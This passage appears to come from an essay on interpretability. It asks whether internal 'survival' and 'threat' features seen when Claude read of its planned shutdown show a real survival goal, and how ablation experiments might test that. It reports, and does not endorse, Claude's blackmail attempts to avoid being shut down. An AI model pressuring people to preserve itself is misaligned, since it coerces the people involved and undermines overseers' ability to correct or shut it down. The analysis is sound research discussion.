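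The lack of a definition begins to matter in the blackmail scenario. When Claude read that the executive was going to shut it down, the lens showed "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Those words could mean that Claude wanted to survive, that it understood the email as a threat to the assistant, as any reader would, or that it was working out what an AI in a story like this would do. The list of words would look much the same in all three cases. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a model uses the same internal patterns for an emotion whether the emotion belongs to the user, to a character or to the model's own persona.

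Researchers can narrow this down by experiment. They might remove "survival" and see whether the blackmail attempts stop, or check whether the same pattern drives the model's choices in scenes where somebody else is in danger. But they still have to decide which results would show that the model has survival as a goal and which would show that it is only thinking about survival. They could say that a model has a goal if it acts to achieve it in enough different situations. That defines goals by behaviour, though, and the reason for looking inside was that a model may behave differently in situations people can't arrange.
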